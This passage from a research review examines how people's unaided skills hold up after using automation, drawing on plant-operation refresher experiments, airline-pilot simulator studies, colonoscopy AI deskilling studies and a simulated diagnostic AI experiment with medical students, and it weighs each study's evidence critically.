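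The students trained in the first week and started the plant again, without help, in the third. In the second week, a quarter of them did nothing. A practice group started the plant four times with the written procedure available. A skill-test group started it once from memory, after reading that a small town's water supply depended on them. The remaining students did written exercises about the procedure, such as putting its steps in order, then marked their own answers. The table shows how many of the possible mistakes the students made in the third week.

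| Refresher in the second week | Fixed sequence | Conditional steps | Two sequences at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice with the procedure | 26% | 35% | 35% |
| One test from memory | 39% | 60% | 48% |
| Written exercises | 42% | 60% | 43% |
| None | 53% | 67% | 64% |

Across the three studies, students who had any refresher made fewer mistakes than those who had none. Practice was more effective than the single test (p = .001), and the test was no more effective than the written exercises (p = .79). Frank and Kluge conclude that they could not reproduce the testing effect.

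This result is still compatible with the idea that retrieval strengthens a skill, since the practice group had four attempts and the tested group had one. But the practice group could also see the correct procedure and use it to correct whatever it had forgotten, whereas the manual group in the flight-planning experiment had no such reference. Together, the two experiments suggest that correct information matters at least as much as the effort of recall, although nobody has yet varied these factors separately with either task.

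Frank and Kluge nevertheless suggest that a skill test may be the most worthwhile refresher because it takes less time. This is hard to accept for a plant where mistakes are dangerous, because the tested students made mistakes at 60 per cent of the opportunities on the task with conditional steps, hardly fewer than students with no refresher at all. They did produce somewhat more purified gas on that task than the students who had practised.

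### How much a single refresher is worth

Kluge, Silbert and colleagues (2019), in *Retention of a standard operating procedure under the influence of social stress*, measured how long the benefit of a refresher lasts once people resume operating a plant. They trained 76 engineering students on the fixed 13-step procedure for starting the plant. In the second week, about half of them spent 30 minutes starting it four times with the written procedure. In the third week, everyone started it five times without help.

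Both groups had produced around 355 litres of purified gas at the end of training. On the first attempt, the students who had had a single half-hour refresher produced about 267 litres, roughly three-quarters of that output, and the others produced about 138 litres, less than two-fifths. By the third attempt the groups no longer differed significantly.

A few minutes at the controls restored most of the procedure for the students without a refresher, so they had not lost it for good. Frank and Kluge describe this kind of forgetting as a loss of access, in which the skill stays in memory but people cannot recall it when they need it. This is reassuring for an operator who has lost an aid only if the first attempt can fail safely. The flight-planning experiment could not have shown such a recovery, because the tablet group had only one session by hand at the end and could not tell which answers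 were wrong.

Kluge and colleagues also put half the students under stress just before the final test, with a mock job interview and mental arithmetic in front of a cold, silent panel. Stressed students started the plant about as well as the others but more often forgot a secondary task, reading a tank level every 50 seconds. The refresher improved performance on both tasks, but stress reduced the tank readings by about as much with a refresher as without one.

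The students in the waste-water experiments had no aid and did not do the task between sessions. Their results show what a refresher does for an unused skill, and they apply to users of an aid only if using it is roughly equivalent to not practising. That seems a fair assumption for a tablet that does the whole task, but it would be a poor one for an aid whose users check its work.

### How often people need to practise

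There is more evidence that refreshers work than about how often people need them. In *Factors Influencing Attenuating Skill Decay in High-Risk Industries*, Klostermann, Conein and colleagues (2022) reviewed 58 studies and concluded that even minor refreshers slow the decline of complex cognitive skills. Their review maps the literature without pooling its results, so it doesn't provide a refresher schedule. In Ruhr University Bochum's (2022) summary of the review, Klostermann adds that feedback during initial training helps people learn and retain such skills. The flight-planning students did not receive this feedback.

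Two more recent studies tested refreshers outside the student laboratory. In *What should I do now?* (2025), Vogel, Conein and colleagues gave 24 trainee chemical technicians a short virtual-reality refresher in emergency procedures, after which they made fewer errors and responded faster. *Impact of a 3-Month Recall Using High-Fidelity Simulation or Screen-Based Simulation* (2025) tested junior anaesthetists six months after they had learned to resuscitate newborn babies. Those given a refresher at three months had retained more, whether they had practised on a realistic simulator or on a screen. According to the same paper, no one has established an ideal interval between refreshers.

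An experiment could test how the time between manual sessions affects the manual performance of people who use an aid. Everyone would have the same number of manual sessions, with feedback, but the number of weeks between sessions would vary. During those weeks, half the participants would use the aid and the rest would not do the task at all. Comparing the two groups would separate the effect of using the aid from the effect of time without manual work.

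Separate manual sessions may not be necessary. The pilots who estimate an answer before looking at the program's answer are practicing the skill and getting feedback within seconds, every time they plan a flight. Students in the tablet group might have kept more of their skill if they had written down their own estimate before each calculation, though none of these experiments tested this. It would have added a few minutes to each session.

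## Manual skill after months or years with little practice

Students in the flight-planning experiment went at most eight weeks without working by hand, but many operators go much longer. Sauer and colleagues retested people on the CAMS spacecraft simulator after eight months without practice, and several teams have tested airline pilots who have flown with automation for years.

### Eight months away from the simulator

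Twenty-five students and staff at the University of Hull, most of them engineers or chemists, learned to run CAMS in about six hours. Thirteen received procedure-based training, in which they followed the steps in a fault-finding guide and got no explanation of how the subsystems affect one another. The other twelve received system-based training, in which the instructor kept asking them to predict what each fault would do to the cabin and explain what they saw. Both groups could use the guide during the tests.

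Everyone took a one-hour test after training. Eight months later, 17 of them took it again after a three-minute warm-up. The test included faults they had practised, new faults of a familiar type, and control panel failures, which disabled both the repair menu and the direct controls for one variable. For example, an operator who lost the cooler and the temperature controls together had to think of cooling the cabin with liquid nitrogen.

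| Share of time the cabin was out of range | First test | Eight months later |
|---|---|---|
| Practised faults | 0.4% | 0.9% |
| New faults of a familiar type | 2.4% | 1.9% |
| Control panel failures | 12.8% | 6.2% |
| Overall | 5.2% | 3.0% |

Control improved overall, although the researchers had expected a decline. It got significantly worse only on practised faults, where the cabin still stayed within its limits more than 99 per cent of the time.

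Diagnosis held up less well. Operators initially misdiagnosed 18 per cent of faults, up from 13 per cent in the first test, though the increase was not significant. Those with procedure-based training took 131 seconds to identify a fault, up from 92, while those with system-based training took 113 seconds, up from 109. Sauer and colleagues conclude that people forget memorised procedures more readily than an understanding of the system. They suggest that the procedure group stayed accurate by spending the extra time with the guide, but they did not record how often anyone used it.

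The guide may also explain why these operators did so much better than the waste-water students, who had to recall their start-up procedure unaided. A CAMS operator who had forgotten something could look it up, and the gauges showed whether a correction was working. The experiment is therefore good evidence of how people perform after a long break when they have a guide, but weaker evidence of how much they remember.

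### Why control did not get worse

The operators made 0.79 manual control actions a minute in the second test, up from 0.42 in the first, and the rate in the procedure group tripled. They also read the flow meters slightly more often and opened the maintenance menu less. Sauer and colleagues suspect that procedure-based training had at first made people too cautious about taking over from the automatic controllers.

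The interview after the first test probably contributed too. The researchers asked each operator about the control panel failures and how to manage them. They tried not to reveal the solutions, but the questions may have led operators to think further about these faults and realise that they could be managed. Average scores for knowledge of the system rose from 1.6 to 2.5 out of 6 between the two assessments. The table fits this explanation, since the large improvement came on the faults that the interview covered. If this explanation is right, the overall figure overstates retention, and results on the practised faults are a better guide to it.

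Operators may also have protected the main task at the expense of the others, as Hockey's theory predicts. Their secondary tasks were to acknowledge alarms quickly and to record the oxygen tank level every three minutes. The researchers put the changes in alarm response time and in control errors on a common scale and subtracted one from the other:

Selectivity = change in alarm response time − change in control errors

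Positive selectivity means that control did better than alarm responses over the eight months. Selectivity rose significantly only during control panel failures, but it can rise without performance on any task getting worse. If control errors fall by one unit and alarm responses stay the same, selectivity is 0 − (−1) = +1. That may be roughly what happened, because control of these faults improved greatly and alarm responses did not slow down overall. Operators did miss more tank recordings (14.9 per cent, compared with 10.9), but that change was not significant either. There is therefore better evidence that they gave priority to the main task than that they neglected the others.

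The experiment had only 17 people, so it could have missed a moderate decline in diagnosis. It had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a change of about 0.7 times the standard deviation of individual changes, and a lower chance of detecting anything smaller. It also tested a complete break from the task, whereas most operators with a decision aid keep working and stop doing only the parts that the aid does.

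### Airline pilots with the automation removed

Airline pilots go months or years with little practice at flying manually. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots in a NASA simulator. They averaged nearly 18,000 flight hours, including 623 in the past year.

The researchers removed the automation in stages. At first everything was on, and the autopilot moved the controls. The pilots then flew by hand with the flight director, a display that shows which control movements to make, and finally with the basic instruments alone. Eleven of the 16 pilots said they at least sometimes flew by hand with the flight director to keep in practice, but only two ever practised without it.

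In a separate test, the pilots lost the flight management computer, which follows the route and determines the next step, and had to navigate with radio beacons and paper charts. They had all learned to do this in training, but none of them had practised it recently.

| Task | Significant errors |
|---|---|
| **Flying by hand from basic instruments** | |
| Staying on course during arrival | 1 of 48 |
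| Keeping within 300 feet of the assigned altitude during arrival | 5 of 48 |
| Staying on the descent path to the runway | 2 of 16 |
| Keeping within 10 knots of the assigned speed after abandoning a landing | 12 of 32 |
| **Navigating without the computer** | |
| Tuning a beacon | 1 of 16 |
| Setting the final approach course | 4 of 16 |
| Identifying the point at which to abandon the landing | 7 of 16 |
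| Flying the correct heading after abandoning the landing | 6 of 16 |

Casner and colleagues conclude that hand control and instrument scanning were mostly intact. That is fair for staying on course, but generous for the busy climb after an abandoned landing. Pilots missed the assigned speed 38 per cent of the time in that climb, compared with 6 per cent when they had the flight director. (One sentence in the paper gives this comparison the wrong way round, but the reported odds ratio of 9 matches the figures here.)

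The navigation errors were more serious. Four pilots read an altitude from the chart, said it aloud and then failed to descend to it. Only one pilot completed the whole exercise without a mistake. The pilots had trouble keeping track of where they were and what they had to do next. They didn't need to remember the route, because they had charts, and nearly all of them still knew how to tune a beacon and fly to it.

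The researchers also secretly disabled the system that warns of instrument faults, then gave each pilot three faulty instruments. Almost every pilot noticed that something was wrong, but many did not follow it up. When one altimeter lagged, five pilots did not compare it with the other cockpit altimeters, and all five strayed from their altitude. Only nine of the 16 correctly diagnosed a faulty heading indicator.

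Pilots had the most trouble with false airspeed readings. Fifteen pilots diagnosed the problem, but 15 also flew slowly enough to set off the stall warning. Half the pilots set it off at least four times, and one did so 13 times. At the first warning, 14 pilots lowered the nose but only five added thrust.

These results do not show how much skill the pilots had lost, because nobody had tested them when they still navigated by beacon. The tasks also differ in difficulty. Even a pilot in full practice might fail to cope with false airspeed readings, and pilots who said they had practised handling confusing instrument readings in recent training did no better than the rest.

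An older experiment does have a before-and-after comparison. As Casner and colleagues describe it, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer (1971) trained people to fly on instruments and retested them after four months without flying. Their control of the aircraft had held up well, but their cognitive skills, including memory for procedures, had deteriorated significantly. This result makes it more likely that the airline pilots had lost some of their skill at navigation.

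Manzey and colleagues found nearly the opposite in AutoCAMS, where students who had used the most automated aid had trouble with manual control but not with diagnosis. Both results fit if retention depends on how well people learned a skill and whether they still use it. The students had barely learned manual control before the aid began doing it for them, but they kept checking diagnoses. The pilots had practised hand control for years before relying on automation, but had stopped navigating for themselves. If so, designers cannot tell which skills are at risk just by classing them as manual or mental.

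### What the pilots were thinking about

Pilots are supposed to monitor what the computer does, for example by checking its descent point with a rough calculation of their own. Casner and colleagues reasoned that pilots who did this would keep their navigation skills.

About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the task at hand, a broader aspect of the flight, such as planning ahead, or something unrelated. With all the automation on, 20 per cent of their thoughts were unrelated to the flight. The figure fell to 12 per cent when they flew by hand with the flight director, and to 7 per cent without it.

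Pilots who reported more unrelated thoughts made more navigation errors (r = .56) and set off the stall warning more often when the airspeed readings were false (r = .76). Unrelated thoughts did not predict manual control errors. With 16 pilots, these estimates are rough, and the true correlation for navigation could be from about .1 to .8.

Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots who let their minds wander while the automation flies lose their cognitive skills through disuse. When the pilots had to navigate without the computer, only 5 per cent of their thoughts were unrelated to the flight, so most of them were concentrating when they made their errors. This counts against the simpler explanation that they made mistakes because they were distracted at the time. But the correlation between mind wandering and errors could also reflect some other difference between pilots, such as tiredness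 or general ability.

Casner and colleagues want research on whether active monitoring preserves these skills, but doubt people can stay focused on a system that rarely fails.

### Precise control and recent landings

A larger study seems to contradict the finding that hand control lasts. Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016), in *Flying the Needles*, had 126 randomly selected pilots fly an approach by hand, and found that those who had flown little recently were less precise. All of them worked for one European airline. Haslbeck, Hoermann and Gontar (2018), in *Stirring the Pot*, who analysed the same flights again, give the details of the four groups:

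| Group | Pilots | Landings in past 30 days | Years since flight school | Flight hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-haul first officers | 39 | 16.1 | 5.8 | 3,438 |
| Short-haul captains | 30 | 16.6 | 18.1 | 11,276 |
| Long-haul first officers | 28 | 2.4 | 12.2 | 7,204 |
| Long-haul captains | 29 | 3.5 | 24.4 | 14,969 |

The autopilot and flight director failed eight minutes before touchdown at Munich, in a gusty wind with cloud down to 270 feet. The pilots had to follow the radio beams that mark the runway's centreline and the descent path by hand. Whether they flew short-haul or long-haul best predicted their accuracy, and the long-haul pilots were less accurate. Recent practice mattered significantly more than total flight hours or the time since flight school.

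The mix of groups makes this finding more convincing because it helps separate lack of practice from age. Comparing only long-haul captains with short-haul first officers could confuse the two, since the captains are older. But the short-haul captains had left flight school six years earlier than the long-haul first officers and made about seven times as many landings a month.

*A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots* (Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, 2014) compared 27 long-haul captains with 30 short-haul first officers, apparently in an earlier stage of the same project. The captains' average error was more than twice the first officers' on both beams. Seven captains and two first officers strayed beyond the licensing limit of one dot on the cockpit scale. An exact test on those counts gives a p-value of about .07, but the difference in average error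 was clear (p < .001).

The apparent conflict with Casner and colleagues arises largely because the two teams defined errors differently. Casner and colleagues counted a pilot in the 747 simulator as off course only when the needle reached the end of its scale, normally at least two dots. The long-haul captains' largest drift to the right of the centreline averaged 0.65 dots, compared with 0.30 for the first officers. By the 747 standard, neither average would count as an error.

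The two teams also made different comparisons. The 747-400 is a long-haul aircraft, so its pilots probably resembled the long-haul group at the European airline. Casner and colleagues compared the same pilots under different amounts of automation, and had no group who landed every other day to show what regular practice would have achieved. Their pilots were also volunteers, whereas Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues avoided relying on volunteers because they expected the more skilled pilots to come forward. Together, the studies suggest that experienced pilots can still keep an aircraft on course by hand after years of little practice, but less precisely than pilots who land often.

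Practice may not have caused the whole difference. Every short-haul pilot flew an Airbus A320 and every long-haul pilot an A340, which is more than four times as heavy. But Airbus designed the two to handle alike, and in the 2018 analysis precise control was related to recent practice, especially among long-haul pilots. If that relationship holds among pilots of the same aircraft, aircraft type cannot be the only cause. In the comparison of 57 pilots, the first officers had also done more hand flying in their latest simulator training, while the captains had worked more on decisions.

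Some of the imprecision may reflect how much error pilots were willing to tolerate. On the descent path, 78 per cent of short-haul pilots mainly made frequent corrections, compared with 57 per cent of long-haul pilots. The long-haul pilots more often let a small, steady error stand. Pilots were told to fly as accurately as possible, but a pilot may still leave small errors uncorrected out of habit or to save effort. Researchers could test this by sounding a tone whenever a pilot drifted by a quarter of a dot. If the long-haul pilots then flew as precisely as the short-haul pilots, they would have kept the skill and lost only the habit of correcting small errors.

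*Flying the Needles* compared pilots who landed often with pilots who landed rarely. Both groups used a great deal of automation, yet the paper attributes the erosion of manual skill to automation. The results support giving long-haul crews more landings, for example by letting them also fly short-haul routes, as Haslbeck and Hoermann recommend. The study does not show how much precision a pilot would gain by switching off the autopilot more often on the same number of flights.

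### Pilots returning after up to two years

*Cognitive Skill Degradation: Phase III* (Lubold, Finseth and colleagues, 2024), a study funded by the US Federal Aviation Administration, compared eight current airline pilots with eight who had not flown airliners for 6 to 12 months and eight who had not flown them for 12 to 24 months. Half of each group flew from Phoenix to Los Angeles in an A320 simulator, and the other half flew the same route in a Boeing 737 simulator.

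The skills that faded most were those needed to operate the automation. Pilots who had been away for more than a year often knew what information they wanted but not where to find it in the flight management computer. Three of these pilots took off without switching on the flight director, and two of them then could not find the switch. One A320 pilot who could not work out what the automation was doing turned it off and flew by hand.

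All 24 pilots made stable approaches to Los Angeles, but their automation was working, so the landings are weak evidence about hand control. The 737 pilots who had been away longest took significantly longer than current pilots to set up the cockpit and brief their colleague, but the A320 groups did not differ significantly. Each group had only four pilots, so either result could easily change in a larger study.

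One task shows why a study like this needs current pilots for comparison. Air traffic control told the crews to wait in a holding pattern, which they had to enter in the computer. Six of the eight pilots who had been away for 6 to 12 months entered it wrongly, but so did three of the eight current pilots and three of the eight who had been away longest. Absence does not explain that pattern well. Casner and colleagues did not test a comparison group of current pilots, so some of the errors they found may also be common among pilots in full practice.

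Eleven of the pilots who had been away returned five months later. As in the first session, controllers asked them to climb to a new altitude within a set time. Five accepted, and three of those miscalculated the rate of climb they needed. Lubold and colleagues see this as possible evidence that the ability to estimate fades, though they had made the calculation harder. In the first session, controllers had asked for a climb of 4,000 feet in two minutes, or 2,000 feet a minute.

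Pilots may not notice that their manual skill has declined. In the study by Lubold and colleagues, some pilots described doing things that the recordings showed they had not done. The Flight Safety Foundation describes a study in which 30 airline pilots flew five basic instrument manoeuvres without automation. The pilots believed they had kept a high level of skill, but their performance on all five fell below the standard for a US airline pilot's certificate. In a survey reported by BALPA (2022), the British airline pilots' union, pilots rated their first duty after pandemic furlough at a median of 8 out of 10. Those ratings may be accurate, but an airline that used them to decide who needed practice could overlook pilots who had lost skill but were still confident.

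## Endoscopists working without AI after using it

Hospitals routinely record what doctors find during colonoscopies, examinations of the large bowel with a flexible camera. Researchers can therefore compare the same doctors' unaided work before and after they start using AI, a comparison Casner and colleagues could not make for airline pilots.

The doctor, an endoscopist, looks for growths called polyps and removes them. Some polyps are adenomas, which can develop into cancer. A computer-aided detection system analyses the video during the examination and marks suspected polyps on the screen. The doctor still steers the camera, judges each mark and removes the polyp, so the degree of automation is low. Of the aids in earlier sections, the system most resembles the one that highlighted aircraft in simulated air traffic control.

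The usual measure of an endoscopist's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Doctors with higher rates tend to prevent more cancer. But the rate also depends on how many of the patients have adenomas. If 35 of every 100 patients have an adenoma and a doctor detects adenomas in 80 per cent of those patients, the detection rate is 28 per cent. If only 28 of the next 100 patients have an adenoma, the doctor's rate falls to 22.4 per cent with no change in skill.

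### Four Polish centres

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) found in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* that the rate fell by about that much at four centres in Poland after AI was introduced. The centres introduced it in November and December 2021 as part of a trial. From then on, the equipment automatically switched the AI on for some dates and off for others.

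The researchers examined records from about three months before AI was introduced and three months after. They left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the introduction, to allow for the time the doctors needed to get used to AI. The same 19 doctors worked in both periods. Each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged nearly 28 years of experience.

| | Before AI arrived | Afterwards, AI off | Afterwards, AI on |
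|---|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopies | 795 | 648 | 734 |
| At least one adenoma found | 226 (28.4%) | 145 (22.4%) | 186 (25.3%) |

The adenoma detection rate without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusted for patients' age, sex and reason for referral, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31 per cent lower than before (odds ratio 0.69, interval 0.53 to 0.89).

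These figures measure return-to-manual performance even though the AI never failed. The doctors had been using an aid and then did the task alone, knowing that it was off, as in the last block of the AutoCAMS experiment by Manzey and colleagues. Unlike the students in that experiment, the doctors repeatedly got their aid back.

### What else changed that winter

The doctors did 1,382 of these colonoscopies in the second period, up from 795 in the first. Poland had suspended its bowel screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. Busier doctors may have inspected the bowel more quickly, and the study has no data on how long they took. But their total workload may have risen by less than these counts imply, because some of these examinations probably replaced screening examinations that the study did not count.

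The patients also changed. Their median age fell from 62 to 59, which would lower the detection rate, while the share of men rose from 38 to 45 per cent, which would raise it. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for sex and for whether patients were at least 60, but this adjustment doesn't distinguish a patient of 40 from one of 59. The remaining error is probably modest. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) found that in Norway each extra five years of age raised the odds of finding a polyp by 17 per cent. At that rate, a three-year difference would lower the odds by about 9 per cent, far less than the 31 per cent in Poland.

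The reason for the examination could matter more. Norwegian doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 56 per cent of patients who were under surveillance after an earlier polyp or cancer, but in only 30 per cent of those with symptoms. In Poland the reason was unknown for 37 per cent of patients, and the adjustment grouped them with surveillance patients. If the waiting list brought in more low-risk patients, the adjustment might not have corrected for the change.

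Selective use of AI is less of a concern, because the date determined whether it was on, so doctors could not reserve it for difficult patients. Staff might have booked certain patients on certain days, but nothing in the study suggests that they did.

The most serious weakness is the lack of a control group of doctors at similar centres who worked without AI over the same months. Budzyń and colleagues reply that they kept the periods short, and that such experienced doctors were unlikely to change much in a few months. This is a good answer to the suggestion that the doctors' skill was changing anyway, but it does not address changes in the patients or the season, which *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, also lists as possible explanations.

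The results with AI on give some reason to suspect that a change in the patients lowered the detection rate. If the doctors had only become worse at working alone, a useful aid should have brought them back to at least their old rate of 28.4 per cent, but they reached only 25.3 per cent. A drop in the number of patients with adenomas would lower the later rates both with and without AI. So would doctors paying less attention whether or not the AI was on. The difference between 28.4 and 25.3 per cent was also not statistically significant in the adjusted analysis.

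Budzyń and colleagues draw a different conclusion from the same numbers. They suggest that randomised trials may exaggerate the benefit of AI, because the doctors in those trials also used AI on other patients and may have become worse at working without it. This is possible, but it assumes that AI caused the fall in Poland. The gap there between days with AI and days without it could also be due to chance (p is about .2 on the published counts).

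The fall was also very uneven. The five female doctors' rate fell from 37.5 to 22.4 per cent, while the 14 male doctors' rate fell from 25.2 to 22.4 per cent, which could easily be chance. The centres with the highest initial rates fell furthest. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this may be regression to the mean, since a centre with an unusually high rate has probably had some luck and will tend to fall back. But that explains only which centres fell most. The doctors were not selected for high initial rates, so regression to the mean should not have lowered the average. The unevenness does make the average less certain, because the statistical model allowed doctors to differ in their usual detection rate but apparently not in how much it changed.

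Two other measures did not fall significantly, but this is weaker evidence against skill loss than it sounds. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) raises this common objection, calling the results hard to square with real skill loss. The average number of adenomas found per colonoscopy fell from 0.54 to 0.43. This 20 per cent drop is almost the same as the 21 per cent drop in the detection rate, but it missed significance (p = .07) because the number of adenomas varies so much between patients. The number of advanced adenomas, those most likely to become cancer, did not change, but doctors found so few that the true number could have fallen or risen by nearly half.

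### Lost skill or less attention

Even if AI did cause the fall, disuse is an unlikely reason. The doctors still did nearly half of their colonoscopies in the second period (648 of 1,382) without AI. The 734 examinations with AI come to about 39 per doctor, compared with the thousands each had done before. Airline pilots who had rarely flown by hand for years could still keep an aircraft on course, so it would be surprising if a few dozen examinations with AI had erased a skill that these doctors were still using every week.

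A change in attention could happen much faster. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who come to rely on an aid become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they work without it. They cite an experiment by Troya and colleagues in which endoscopists moved their eyes less when AI was marking polyps. This supports the idea that endoscopists come to rely on the AI, but not that they are less attentive without it, because the AI was on at the time. Recording doctors' eye movements while they work without AI, both before and after they begin using it, would test the second claim.

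Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) prefer the term skill reallocation in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a published letter with the same title as the study. They suggest that doctors who can count on the AI to spot polyps may spend less effort scanning each image and more exposing the whole bowel lining or judging what they find. They overstate the evidence when they say the study shows this already happening, because it didn't measure how doctors searched or how well they did anything else.

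The letter also recommends regular periods of work with the AI switched off, to maintain unaided detection. This is sensible where doctors would otherwise use AI all the time. But the Polish doctors already had such periods, and they found fewer adenomas during them. If the effect is real, switching the AI off for half of the examinations did not prevent it. Doctors might also need feedback on what they miss, or a reminder on AI-off days that the software won't flag anything for them.

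Replying to this and other letters, Budzyń and two co-authors call the study hypothesis-generating and ask for trials with proper control conditions. They also cite *Flying the Needles* as evidence that automation has diminished pilots' manual skills. That comparison adds little, because the pilots who flew less precisely had made far fewer landings, while the endoscopists were examining more patients than before.

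### Looking for the same fall elsewhere

Pedersen and colleagues came closest to repeating the Polish study, and found no decline. Thirteen Norwegian endoscopists worked first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. They aimed for at least 100 colonoscopies in each phase, and did 5,013 in total. Before the study, six had done more than 1,000 colonoscopies and seven between 100 and 1,000. The researchers measured the share of colonoscopies in which doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, a measure they could record without waiting for a laboratory to identify the tissue.

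| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Neither group's unaided performance changed significantly between the first phase and the last. For the experienced doctors, the odds ratio was 0.93 (interval 0.76 to 1.12). The lower end corresponds to a fall of about five percentage points, so a moderate decline remains possible. The two studies also don't clearly contradict each other. If we set aside the difference in what they measured, the gap between their odds ratios, 0.69 and 0.93, could still be due to chance (p ≈ .07).

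Both results could also be right. Pedersen and colleagues, one of whom also worked on the Polish study, point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Any bad effect might fade once doctors stop using AI. The average for the final phase could also hide a short dip at its start. Analysing each doctor's first 20 colonoscopies after the removal separately might reveal one.

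The Norwegian measure also excluded polyps smaller than 5 millimetres, which count towards the Polish rate if they are adenomas. Doctors who had become slightly less watchful would presumably miss small polyps first. But the Norwegian measure included sessile serrated lesions, precancerous polyps that the Polish rate left out. Budzyń and his co-authors had suggested in their reply that detection of these lesions could decline more, because they take more effort to find. The Norwegian result does not support that idea, at least for the larger lesions.

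A third possibility is that the experienced Norwegian doctors never relied on the AI, so removing it would have had little effect on their performance. The AI did not raise their detection rate while it was on, and some found its sound signal disturbing.

The result for the less experienced doctors is harder to interpret. Their first and last phases were about 17 months apart on average, long enough for many beginners to improve without aid. No group went without AI throughout, so a lack of change could hide improvement the doctors would have made with more unaided practice. Three of the seven doctors also did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

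*Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) summarises a larger study, in which 53 endoscopists did 4,712 colonoscopies on matched patients over three years, some with AI and some without. Doctors whose earlier detection rate had been at least 25 per cent kept improving in their unaided examinations, while the others showed no significant change. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls this a reassuring signal. The result is reassuring, particularly because regression to the mean should have lowered the better doctors' rates. But they might have improved even more without AI, and this study, like the earlier one, had no group that never used it.

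Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that doctors who had trained with AI did better on quality measures when they later worked independently. The study followed only six doctors, so ordinary differences in ability could explain the result.

### Students who learned from a diagnostic AI

Controlled experiments on medical diagnosis supply the missing comparison group, but participants' exposure to AI is much shorter. Vicente, Matute and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning systems as mentors in human learning*, randomly assigned 86 medical students to work with or without a simulated AI. The students decided whether tissue samples showed an invented disease. Each sample was a square of dark and light cells, and the diagnosis depended on which colour was more common. All the students learned this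 rule and practised it on 12 samples.

They then classified 60 samples. The AI gave correct advice on 50 and wrong advice on the other 10, all of which had 40 per cent dark cells and 60 per cent light cells. Nobody received feedback. Finally, both groups classified 25 new samples without AI.

| Errors in the unaided phase | Had used the AI | Had worked alone |
|---|---|---|
| Type of sample the AI had got wrong | 26% | 1% |
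| Other samples with a correct answer | 0% | 2% |

Across the two rows combined, the students who had used the AI were right about 94 per cent of the time, and the control group about 98 per cent. This average difference is small even though the AI group did much worse on one type of case. The AI group also carried the mistake over to samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which have no correct answer. On these, they gave the answer that matched the AI's error 76 per cent of the time, compared with 39 per cent in the control group.

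The students had known the right rule, and the control group's results show that it was easy to apply, but they learned a wrong exception to it from ten pieces of bad advice. Their error was therefore not due to skill loss or missed practice. With AutoCAMS, two hours of use left fault diagnosis intact, but that aid was wrong only once, and the alarm stayed on after a wrong repair order, whereas the medical students had no such signal. The students were tested immediately afterwards, so the experiment does not show whether the error would have lasted until the next day.

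Feedback may be important here. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues, 2026) discusses a 2026 study by Cabitza and Vicente of how people learn to diagnose with different kinds of AI support. Participants' later unaided accuracy depended on the kind of support, particularly on whether they had received feedback after each case. Cabitza and Vicente attribute the better results to knowledge participants had picked up from the AI.

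Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues note that the participants may only have become more willing to give a certain answer. Someone who starts calling 70 per cent of samples positive instead of 50 per cent, without getting any better at telling them apart, will see their accuracy rise from 50 to 70 per cent on positive samples and fall from 50 to 30 per cent on negative ones. If the test contained mostly positive samples, their overall accuracy would rise, which would look like learning.

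The adenoma detection rate has the same weakness, since it does not count the harmless polyps a doctor removes. The Polish doctors might have seen as many polyps as before but become more selective about which to remove. Comparing the number of harmless polyps removed in each period would help show whether that happened.

Training with AI sometimes makes little difference. In *Artificial intelligence-assisted training for proximal caries diagnosis by undergraduate dental students*, a randomised experiment on finding tooth decay in X-rays, students who trained with AI had overall diagnostic scores comparable to those of students who trained conventionally. Average error increased between the first and last tests only in the conventional group, but the researchers treat this as a lead for further work because it was one of several secondary comparisons.

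### Months in a clinic and hours in a simulator

Clinical records cover experienced doctors treating real patients over months, which a two-hour simulation cannot. Only the records can show whether doctors stay attentive once an aid is part of their daily work. But a simulator contains a known number of faults, and the experimenter can match them before and after participants use the aid. Nobody knows how many adenomas the Polish doctors missed, so a change in the patients can be mistaken for a change in the doctors' performance.

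Researchers could show endoscopists recorded colonoscopies with known polyps before their hospital introduces AI and again several months later. Doctors at hospitals still waiting for AI would watch the same recordings as a control group. If only the AI users missed more polyps the second time, differences in patients or season could not explain the decline. However, doctors may concentrate harder in a test than on a busy afternoon, so good results would be stronger evidence against a loss of skill than against a loss of attention.

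Detecting a loss of attention would still require real examinations. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a six-point fall relative to doctors without AI, researchers would need about 1,700 unaided colonoscopies from each group in each period, or nearly 7,000 altogether. Differences between doctors in how they respond to AI would increase that number.
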